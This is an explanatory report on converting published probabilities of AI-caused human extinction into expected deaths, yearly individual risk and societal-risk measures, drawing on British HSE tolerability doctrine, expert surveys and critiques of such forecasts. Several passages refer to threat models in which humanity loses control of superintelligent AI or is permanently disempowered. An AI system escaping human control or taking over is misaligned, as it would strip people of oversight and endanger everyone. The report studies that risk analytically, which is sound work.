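# Converting a probability of human extinction into expected deaths, individual risk and F-N curves

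## The three measures of deadly risk and what regulators use them for

Estimates of the chance of human extinction usually take the form of a percentage and a date, such as "5% by 2100". Safety regulators decide such things as whether a chemical works may run beside a housing estate or how strong a dam must be. A typical figure of theirs is "one in a million per year", meaning the chance that a hazard kills a particular person in a particular year. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the 5% is the chance that everybody dies, and it covers more than seven decades. Although 5% is 50,000 times one in a million, this doesn't make the first risk 50,000 times the second.

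The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace and industrial danger, strictly defines a risk in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) as the probability that a specified undesirable event will happen in a specified period. Two risks are therefore comparable only if the events and the periods match. To express an extinction probability in a regulator's units, one has to change the period from decades to a year and describe the event in one of the three ways regulators use.

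### Expected deaths, individual risk and societal risk

Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Engineers call the yearly figure the potential loss of life, or PLL. Haugen and Rausand illustrate the calculation with American roads in *How to measure Risk?*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. With 15 million accidents a year and one death per 300 accidents, the toll is 50,000 deaths a year.

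In probability theory, an "expected" number of deaths is an average weighted by probability, not a prediction. If a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of bursting and drowning 1,000 people, its expected toll is one death a year. The actual toll in any year will be either zero, which is far more likely, or 1,000.

Expected deaths measure total harm, and regulators use them mainly to decide how much to spend on safety. Someone choosing between two flood barriers can compare how many deaths each would be expected to prevent and how much each would cost. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the regulator's general account of how it reaches decisions, calls this kind of comparison a utility-based criterion. The weakness of a total is that it doesn't show who bears the risk. A factory could have a very low expected toll and still expose the one family living at its fence to a high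 chance of death.

Individual risk, the probability per year that a given hazard kills a given person, fills that gap. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the usual formula: the yearly probability of the accident multiplied by the probability that the person dies if it happens. When everyone in a group faces the same individual risk, the group's expected deaths per year are that risk times the number of people. Haugen and Rausand reverse this calculation for American roads, dividing 50,000 deaths by 200 million inhabitants to get 2.5 x 10^-4 per person per year, or 1 in 4,000.

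An average of that sort can mislead if the group is badly chosen. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where a national average risk of one in twenty million is meaningless because most people do not hang-glide. The relevant figure is the risk to those who do. For an industrial plant, the regulator therefore calculates the risk to somebody who lives within a stated distance or follows a stated pattern of life. The purpose is fairness, and HSE describes the premise as every individual's unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this sets a limit on the risk that anyone may have to bear.

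A ceiling of this kind can hold for every person while the total expected deaths grow without limit. TU Delft illustrates this with a fairly safe car. Suppose technical failure in this car causes a death with a probability of 10^-5 per year, or 1 in 100,000. An individual buyer may well accept that, since the average Dutch death rate in traffic is about four times as high. If the maker sells 1,000 cars in the Netherlands, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, or one death a century. If it sells 10 million, the risk to each driver is the same, but the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and the public may well become indignant.

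The textbook uses cars to contrast individual and societal risk, but there "societal risk" means the expected number of deaths, which grows with car sales even though the deaths occur in separate accidents. In the narrower sense, societal risk is the relation between how often a hazard causes multiple deaths and how many people it kills. TU Delft illustrates this with two installations. One fails with a probability of 1 in 100 per year and kills one person, and the other fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year and kills 100. Both have a PLL of 0.01 expected deaths a year, but only the second can kill many people at once. Engineers show the difference on an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people against N.

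HSE's nuclear document gave two reasons for giving a hundred deaths in one accident more weight than a hundred separate deaths. First, everyone has to die somehow, so people tend to take scattered accidental deaths less seriously than one event with the same toll. Second, a large accident has consequences beyond the deaths and raises questions of responsibility and public accountability. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 killed and injured people, but it also disrupted a region, destroyed a plant, cut electricity production and spread fear across borders. Ideally, HSE would have put a value on all these harms and multiplied it by the accident's probability to get the "detriment". It conceded that there were no agreed rules for this calculation, so it used a simpler measure, the chance of an accident that kills roughly a given number of people. An F-N curve is a similar substitute for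 a full measure of harm, based on deaths because they can be counted.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the pairing of individual and societal risk to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped pioneer probabilistic risk analysis. Starr used the terms for two systems of values. Under his individual system, disabling one person for a year harms society more than disabling 365 people for a day each. The conversions use the modern meanings, in which individual risk is the annual probability that one person dies and societal risk is the probability of an event with many deaths.

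### The three bands of British practice

British regulators judge a measured risk by placing it in one of three bands. The scheme grew out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk from nuclear power stations, so that the public and Parliament could form an opinion on them. HSE published a document in response in 1988 and revised it in 1992, after public comment and a second inquiry at Hinkley Point. By 2001 HSE had widened the framework to cover, in principle, all the hazards it regulates.

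The top band holds intolerable risks. The regulator refuses these whatever benefits the activity brings, unless the operator can change the activity to reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. The bottom band holds broadly acceptable risks, which people regard as trivial in daily life and which the regulator does not usually press anyone to reduce further. The opening figure, an individual risk of one in a million per year, is HSE's guideline for the top of this band. HSE had earlier compared that level to the risk of electrocution at home. Other numerical limits on individual risk mark the bottom of the top band.

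Tolerable risks lie between the two. HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it, which means taking it more or less as it stands. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, and keep reducing it where possible. An operator in this band must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

In law, ALARP means that the operator must pay for a further safety measure unless the expense is in gross disproportion to the risk. The test is deliberately weighted towards safety, so the operator must keep spending beyond the point where another pound buys less than a pound's worth of safety, which is where an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would stop. The higher the risk, the further beyond that point the operator must go. HSE expects an operator just under the intolerable line to make a considerable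 effort even for a marginal improvement, while at the lower end of the band it may not be worth spending anything. HSE's guidance on ALARP identifies the leading case as *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, which concerned whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Court of Appeal held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it, and that cost counts for less as the risk rises.

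HSE uses the measures differently across the bands. Fairness governs the top band, where a person's right to protection overrides any benefit to others. In the middle and lower bands, HSE mainly weighs costs against benefits, and expected deaths matter most. HSE also requires attention to "societal concerns", which include societal risk as well as matters such as harm to children or distrust of whoever runs the hazard. These concerns can override the calculations. In the late 1990s the British public's risk of death from the use of gas was about 1 in 1.5 million per year, low enough for the bottom band. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at higher risk than the average.

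HSE holds that society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. The three tests in HSE's nuclear document already allowed a regulator to refuse a hazard for either the size of the risk or the nature of the outcome. The view that no probability of extinction is low enough to tolerate is therefore consistent with British safety doctrine. However, HSE attached no figure to refusals based on the nature of the outcome, so they provide no numerical limit to compare with a probability of extinction.

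The framework is still in force, though there is some argument about who should be responsible for it. In June 2025, HSE said it was moving the text to web pages and had no intention of changing the principles. In the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the taskforce argued that nuclear regulators had become too cautious and that the government should define the national standard of tolerable risk in their place. In a March 2026 statement published by UK Parliament, the government promised an independent panel on how the nuclear sector interprets the framework. The dispute is about when caution at a nuclear site becomes wasteful, and it does not affect the definitions of the three measures.

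### From industrial sites to extinction

All these limits were developed with particular sites and activities in mind, and even the worst accidents considered would leave a society able to investigate them and change its rules. To judge the societal risk of nuclear stations, HSE used as its reference an accident that would kill 100 to 1,000 people, immediately or eventually. It compared this with the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where a survey had examined the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. The worst post-war accident in Western Europe that it could cite was the overtopping of a dam in northern Italy in 1963, which killed more than 2,000 people. Human extinction would kill 8.3 billion, about four million times as many.

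HSE warned that its criteria for accidents with many deaths apply directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Applying them to human extinction is even more doubtful. Part of the reasoning behind the criteria also assumes there are survivors, since HSE worries about public trust in regulators and government after a disaster.

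Khlaaf and Myers West point out that governments and international bodies have not yet agreed on how much risk from AI systems is tolerable, so any comparison between an AI extinction estimate and a safety limit has to use a limit from another field. They object that AI companies and safety organisations are setting their own tolerances, based on existential risks that Khlaaf and Myers West consider speculative, and they want democratic institutions to decide instead. HSE took much the same view of nuclear power, saying that experts can supply the figures but that the people who have to bear the risk should share in the final judgement.

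All the conversions use the same example, a 5% extinction probability over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, with the world population fixed at 8.3 billion to keep the arithmetic simple. The extinction probability is the stated chance that every human dies as a result of a given cause within a stated period, called the horizon. A constant annual rate of about 6.9 x 10^-4, or roughly 1 in 1,440 per year, gives a 5% probability over this horizon. The 5% is only a placeholder, because published estimates for AI differ widely, as do the events and horizons they cover.

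## Choosing the estimate to convert

Newspapers often list estimates of AI risk side by side under the label p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Some people count only literal extinction as a catastrophe, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Before converting an estimate, one therefore has to establish which event it covers, over what period, and whether it depends on some condition. If it comes from a group of people, one also has to establish whether it is the mean or the median of their answers.

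### The event, the period and the condition

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has polled AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The general question was how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment could leave billions of people alive but no longer in control of the world. A researcher who answers 10% may attribute nearly all of that to extinction or hardly any of it, so the answer is an upper bound on that researcher's probability of extinction. Multiplying it by the world's population gives the largest expected death toll consistent with the answer, and the toll the researcher expects could be far lower.

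The same applies to the philosopher Toby Ord's much-cited estimate, in *The Precipice* (2020), of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the following hundred years. He defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through permanent collapse or permanent tyranny as well as extinction.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has given probabilities for outcomes that don't specify how many people die. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives his estimate as 10–25% for things going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole. In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to its later article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

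Some estimates give the probability of a minimum number of deaths rather than of extinction. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and panels, asked its expert panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median probability of 10% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly. With a world population of 8.3 billion, such a catastrophe would kill between 830 million and 8.3 billion people, so a 10% probability corresponds to between 83 million and 830 million expected deaths. An estimate from the MIT AI Risk Initiative sets no such minimum, because it also covers financial losses. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of AI causing over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five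 years, unless developers introduce more safeguards. A purely financial disaster would count, so the event could occur without any deaths.

A probability with no time period can't be converted to a yearly risk. AI Impacts' general question sets no date, so a respondent could be thinking of this century or the next thousand years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also gave no date when he put the risk of extinction at about 50%, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out in a note. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, did give a period when he said publicly in September 2026 that he saw a more than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. A 10% risk over ten years is much higher per year than a 10% risk by 2100. Anyone who accepts the ten-year figure must also accept a risk of at least 10% by 2100,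 because extinction by 2036 is also extinction by 2100.

Conditions are easier to miss, because people often drop them when they repeat a figure. AI Impacts also asked every respondent about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told them to assume that such machines will exist at some point. In 2023 the mean probability of an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome was 9%. Removing the condition requires multiplying by the probability that the machines will exist. Someone who accepts the 9% and thinks there is a 70% chance of such machines by 2100 gets a 6.3% chance (0.7 x 9%) that the machines arrive by 2100 and lead to an extremely bad outcome. The chance that the outcome itself happens by 2100 is lower, because the machines might arrive in 2090 and the bad outcome a century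 later. A complete estimate would also add the chance that less capable AI causes such an outcome.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows how much an estimate can depend on its condition. Its median expert put the probability of the catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 at 2% if AI remains only a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. An unconditional estimate would need a probability for each of these scenarios and for those in between. The most extreme condition comes from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, whose reported 70% within three years applies only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A reader who expects governments to act could accept his figure and still think the overall risk is much lower.

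### Why expected deaths need the mean

Suppose that ten forecasters estimate the probability of extinction, and nine of them say 0.1% while one says 50%. The median, the middle value when the answers are in order, is 0.1%. The mean is 5.09%, about fifty times as high. With a population of 8.3 billion, each of the nine lower estimates implies 8.3 million expected deaths, and the tenth implies 4.15 billion. The average of these ten figures is about 422 million, the same as the mean probability gives. The median probability gives 8.3 million, and would still do so if the tenth forecaster had said 0.2% or 100%.

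The mean is the right choice here because expected deaths are an average. If there is no reason to trust any of the ten forecasters more than the others, there is a nine in ten chance that 0.1% is the right probability and a one in ten chance that 50% is. The overall chance of extinction is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, which is the mean. The median is useful for showing what a typical forecaster thinks, but it leaves out the possibility that the pessimist is right.

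One obvious objection to the mean is that it gives a single eccentric forecaster a great deal of influence. Someone who thinks the tenth forecaster was careless can give that answer less weight, and should say so. Reducing the weight from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 lowers the result to 0.6%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 0.2% here, because they think disagreement is mostly noise around a shared opinion. These methods rest on different judgements about who is likely to be right, which no formula can settle. But using the median by default effectively gives the tenth forecaster's answer no weight, without justifying that choice.

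Actual survey answers are lopsided in much the same way. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the answers of the 1,321 researchers who received AI Impacts' general question in 2023. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk then asked 241 language models the same question, and their answers had a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%. The models' answers are close together, so the choice of average hardly matters for them. But they aren't independent evidence about the risk, since Kauk thinks they probably reflect published text, including the expert polls.

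A median can also hide a change in the mean. Grace and colleagues found that the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%, as in 2016. Journalists sometimes confuse the median with the mean. IFLScience reported the 2023 survey's median of 5% as "the mean prediction", so a reader who converted that figure would have underestimated the expected deaths implied by the true mean.

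### The main published estimates

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that the median answer to the general question had doubled since 2023 to 10%, and the mean had risen to 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The answers were well over a year old at publication and predated all the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026, so all four surveys are best read as a record of past opinion.

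The Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about extinction in its 2022 tournament. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October and brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The 95% confidence intervals for these medians are wide, from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters.

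Estimates attributed to well-known individuals vary between sources, partly because people change their minds and partly because compilers shorten what they said. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, at 50%, while most other sources list him at 10–20%. He made his clearest statement in September 2026, when he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, as International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, at 10–30% and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, while Axios lists them at about 20% and 99.99%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and a prominent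 sceptic, at under 0.01%, but Axios reports that he called any figure a wild guess and extinction "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

| Respondents and date | Event | Horizon | Estimate | Can it be converted into deaths? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | As a ceiling only, with no yearly rate | Kauk |
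| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 100 years | Mean 14.4% | As a ceiling only | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | None | Median 5%, mean 9% | No: conditional, undated and loosely defined | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | As a ceiling only, with no yearly rate | Portfolio |
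| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% | Yes, but the calculation needs the mean | Grace and colleagues |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% | Yes, but the calculation needs the mean | Grace and colleagues |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | As a range only, and conditional | Forecasting Research Institute |
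| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% | As a ceiling only | Ord |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% | No: no death toll and no date | Axios |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 10% | Yes | International Business Times |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% | Yes, as a minimum | Axios |
| Musk, reported 2026 | "Doom", undefined | None | About 20% | No: no defined event and no date | Axios |
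| Yampolskiy, reported 2026 | "Doom", undefined | None | 99.99% | No: no defined event and no date | Axios |
| LeCun, reported 2026 | "Doom", undefined | None | Declined to give one | No: no figure | Axios |

The group estimates that concern extinction alone are medians and date from 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT. The spread of the AI experts' answers gives a lower limit for their mean. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, the median was 3%, and a quarter gave 12% or more. Even if everyone in each quarter gave the lowest answer possible for that quarter, the mean would be about (0 + 0.25 + 3 + 12) / 4, or 3.8%. The running example's 5% by 2100 is somewhat higher, and close to the 4.75% median that Grace and colleagues report for fifteen general experts on existential risk in the same tournament. It doesn't come from AI Impacts' median of 5%, which covers a different event and has no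 time horizon.

The choice of respondents can shift an average as much as the wording does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' general question to people at a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean before the event was 50.5%, three times that of the researchers in 2023. People who attend a talk on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already, though the survey's wording and the two years between the surveys may also have contributed. The organisers of the AI Impacts survey think their own sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences the organisers recruit from.

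### The case against using such numbers

Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue much the same at length in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They are concerned about governments using these estimates, and don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise or to companies using it privately. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that citing an expert's estimate of 10% is not enough unless the expert can show how they arrived at it.

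Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and the estimate depends on these questions.

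A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates rest on shakier assumptions than the asteroid estimates do and don't address loss of control.

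This leaves personal judgement, and experts still disagree widely after months of trying to persuade one another. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' upper-quartile estimate was at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate. AI Impacts' surveys give another reason for doubt, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't use. In 2023, researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing humans at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, which was still 56 years in the 2024 survey. If a change of wording can move a forecast by half a century, the difference between 3% and 5% for extinction means very little.

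Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecasting record, however good, could show skill at judging very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Their forecasts differ only for events with a true probability under 1%, which is one event in a hundred if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even then they differ by less than one percentage point, and luck affects their scores far more than this difference does. With a floor of ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows as 1/ε^4 under the logarithmic scoring rule and as 1/ε^6 under the Brier score, which squares the errors. For a floor of 1%, that is about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under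 the Brier score.

These numbers are so large because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck affects each score separately. If they answer the same questions, their scores cancel wherever they agree, and the same calculation gives roughly 100,000 forecasts under either rule. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Exaggerated small risks are therefore harder to detect than other errors, but they can be detected. The more serious problem is that a forecaster who passed such a test on rare storms and bankruptcies would have shown nothing about their accuracy on AI, which is again the problem of the missing reference class.

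Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) can signal commitment in the AI safety community. Averaging many answers doesn't remove a bias that the respondents share. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite criticism that AI Impacts' surveys attract the more worried researchers, and the response rate in 2024 was only about 10%. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings of the method had made it look less robust than it is. Grace and colleagues had checked for response bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is some reassurance, but within each group, the more worried researchers may still have been more likely to answer.

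Another of their reasons for suspecting that the estimates are inflated has less force when the aim is to calculate expected deaths. The logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens, but barely penalizes overstating a rare risk. A forecaster whose honest view is a range therefore does best to report its mean, although the median may be nearer to what we ordinarily call a belief. An expected-deaths calculation requires the mean, so this incentive leads forecasters to report the right figure.

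### What survives of the objection

The usual reply is that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement. A government that lets companies build more powerful AI is treating the risk as low enough to bear, or believes that restrictions wouldn't reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor make both kinds of judgement themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own estimate of 15% as techno-optimistic, they remarked that it was about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call techno-optimistic, which puts their threshold near 0.015%. They also hold that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader reasonably asked in the comments how they could know this if the forecasts are so unreliable.

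They answer the first part by saying that a government can look for policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, which require no estimate. They add that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, so they examine the reasons for overestimating the risk and set aside the reasons for underestimating it. This is a defensible view of what governments owe their citizens, but it concerns who must justify a policy and is no evidence that the risk is small. Safety regulators often do the reverse and place the burden on the operator who creates the hazard. Looking for policies that are worthwhile at any level of risk also doesn't settle whether to adopt expensive measures that are justified only if the risk is substantial.

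Another comment under the essay points out that, even if one accepts numbers in principle, AI risk has no baseline without intervention. With an asteroid, one can estimate the chance of disaster if nobody intervenes and then how much a deflection mission would reduce it. With AI, one can't separate the two in this way, because making a system do what its user wants is part of making a product that sells. Most published estimates therefore include an unstated guess about how hard people will try to prevent the catastrophe. That guess matters to anyone who wants to know what a particular safety measure would achieve, but it matters less for stating the size of the risk as the forecaster sees it, precautions included.

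If a single figure would suggest too much certainty, one can convert a range by doing the calculation twice. In 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. With a population of 8.3 billion, that is about 21 million expected deaths at the lower end and about a billion at the upper. Half the experts gave answers outside this range, so the true probability could also lie outside it. Converting both ends still shows whether a conclusion holds across ordinary expert disagreement or depends on which expert one chooses.

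Converting a probability of extinction shows what it implies for deaths and yearly risk, which is useful even to someone who rejects the figure. A reader who thinks 5% by 2100 is ten times too high can use 0.5%, and the expected deaths will be exactly a tenth as many. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no published probability of extinction from AI is as well founded as a measured accident rate, that a policy shouldn't rest on a survey average alone, and that forecasters should be asked for their reasoning. Their case is against believing the estimates, so it doesn't rule out converting them.

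## Turning a probability over decades into a yearly rate

The usual way to convert a probability over decades into a yearly rate is to find the constant annual chance that would produce the stated probability over the whole period. The calculation is simple, but it is harder to judge whether the risk is close to constant, and for AI there are good reasons to think it isn't.

### The constant-rate formula

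Suppose that a hazard causes extinction at a constant rate r per year. If one divides the year into n short intervals, the chance of extinction in each is about r/n, and the chance of surviving all of them is (1 - r/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(-r), where e is about 2.718. The chance of surviving T years is then e^(-rT), so the chance P of extinction within T years is

P = 1 - e^(-rT)

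and solving for r gives

r = -ln(1 - P) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the running example P is 0.05 and T is 74. The logarithm gives 0.0513, and dividing by 74 gives 6.9 x 10^-4, or about 1 in 1,440 per year.

r is a rate, not a probability. The probability of extinction within a single year is 1 - e^(-r), which equals r to three figures in the running example. The difference only matters for very high risks. For example, Marcus Williams's conditional figure of 70% within three years gives a rate of 0.40 per year but a yearly probability of 33%.

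Dividing 5% by 74 gives 6.8 x 10^-4 a year, which is 2.5% too low. That error is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the 5% itself, but it grows with the probability, as these figures for a 74-year horizon show.

| Extinction probability | Simple division, P/T | Annual rate, -ln(1 - P)/T | Division is too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000135 | 0.000136 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.00068 | 0.00069 | 2.5% |
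| 25% | 0.0034 | 0.0039 | 13% |
| 50% | 0.0068 | 0.0094 | 28% |
| 90% | 0.012 | 0.031 | 61% |

Dividing the probability by the number of years is accurate enough for any practical purpose when the probability is below about 10%, but it is badly wrong at 90%. Dividing 90% by 74 years gives a chance of about 0.012 per year, which, if constant, adds up to only about 60% over the 74 years.

Division fails at high probabilities because it spreads the risk over years that humanity probably won't reach. On the 90% estimate, extinction is unlikely to happen in 2095, but only because it will probably have happened by then. Anyone still alive at the start of 2095 would face the same danger that year as people did in 2027. A risk limit for a chemical plant protects the people living beside it while it runs, so it should be compared with the chance of extinction in a given year if people have survived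 to the start of that year.

### When the risk is concentrated

A constant yearly rate can imply a long-run probability that the forecaster may not accept. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% within a decade converts to a rate of about 0.0105 per year. If that rate continued until 2100, the cumulative probability would be 54%. His statement doesn't imply this figure, since he may think that the danger will peak early and then fade.

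If the rate varies, the formula still holds for the sum of the yearly rates. In the running example, this sum is 0.0513, and any distribution of it over the 74 years gives the same 5%. Suppose that all the danger falls between 2031 and 2040, while people are first learning to control very capable systems. The rate is about 5 x 10^-3 per year, or 1 in 195, in that decade and zero in every other year. The average over the whole horizon is still 1 in 1,440.

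An average like this can make a short dangerous period look tolerable. If the limit were 1 in 1,000 per year, the average would meet it, even though the risk would be five times the limit for ten years in a row. A longer horizon lowers the average further without making anyone alive in the 2030s safer. If the estimate covered 1,000 years, with the same 5% risk in the same decade and none afterwards, the average would fall to about 1 in 19,500 per year. A regulator would be very unlikely to let the owner of a chemical works offset one dangerous year against seventy safe ones.

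The rate for the current year can mislead in the opposite direction. If the risk rises in equal steps from 2027 to 2100 and adds up to 5%, the rate is about 1 in 54,000 in 2027 and 1 in 730 in 2100, so a government that assessed only the next two years would miss almost all of the risk.

Anyone who converts an estimate should therefore report the highest yearly rate as well as the average. For the risk that falls in one decade, they would report "1 in 1,440 per year on average, 1 in 195 at the peak". The average is enough to calculate total expected deaths, which depend only on the overall probability. Comparing the risk with a yearly limit requires the peak, because the limit is meant to hold in every year.

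A single probability and date don't show when the yearly rate peaks, but probabilities for two dates help. If a forecaster gives 3% for the first ten years and 5% for all 74, the rate is about 3.0 x 10^-3 per year in the first decade and 3.3 x 10^-4 after it, nine times lower. To get the later rate, one converts each probability with -ln(1 - P), subtracts the smaller result from the larger, and divides by the 64 years between the dates. With only one date, one can only state an assumed timing and calculate the resulting peak.

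A constant rate suits a hazard that has the same, independent chance of happening each year, as asteroid strikes roughly do. It may not suit AI, because part of a 5% estimate may reflect doubt about a fact that stays the same from year to year, such as whether people can control a system much more capable than themselves. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that they can't, and that extinction would then follow at a rate of 0.5 per year once such systems exist. If they can, suppose there is no danger. The total is still about 5%, but the chance in the first year of such systems is 2%, nearly thirty times the running example's average. After ten years without disaster, it is about 1 in 7,200 per year, because surviving that long is strong evidence that people can control them.

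### Limits for a single event

In the extreme case, all the danger lies in one decision, such as switching on a particular system. The 5% risk then arises all at once and has no natural yearly rate. Dividing it by 74 years is as arbitrary as dividing it by the single afternoon on which somebody makes the decision. For this reason, *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff's rough collection of historical base rates for AI disaster, keeps separate figures for the risk per event, over ten years and over fifty years. Extinction by asteroid, for instance, has a yearly probability, which is different from the probability that a given impact kills everyone.

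A risk per event has to be compared with a limit per event. Perhaps the first such limit for a global catastrophe came from the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, whose colleagues had considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the scientific analysis at Los Alamos contained no probability from which anyone could have derived such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suspected that Compton had made it up. The figure is still useful as evidence of how large a risk one of the people responsible thought he could take in a single decision during a world war.

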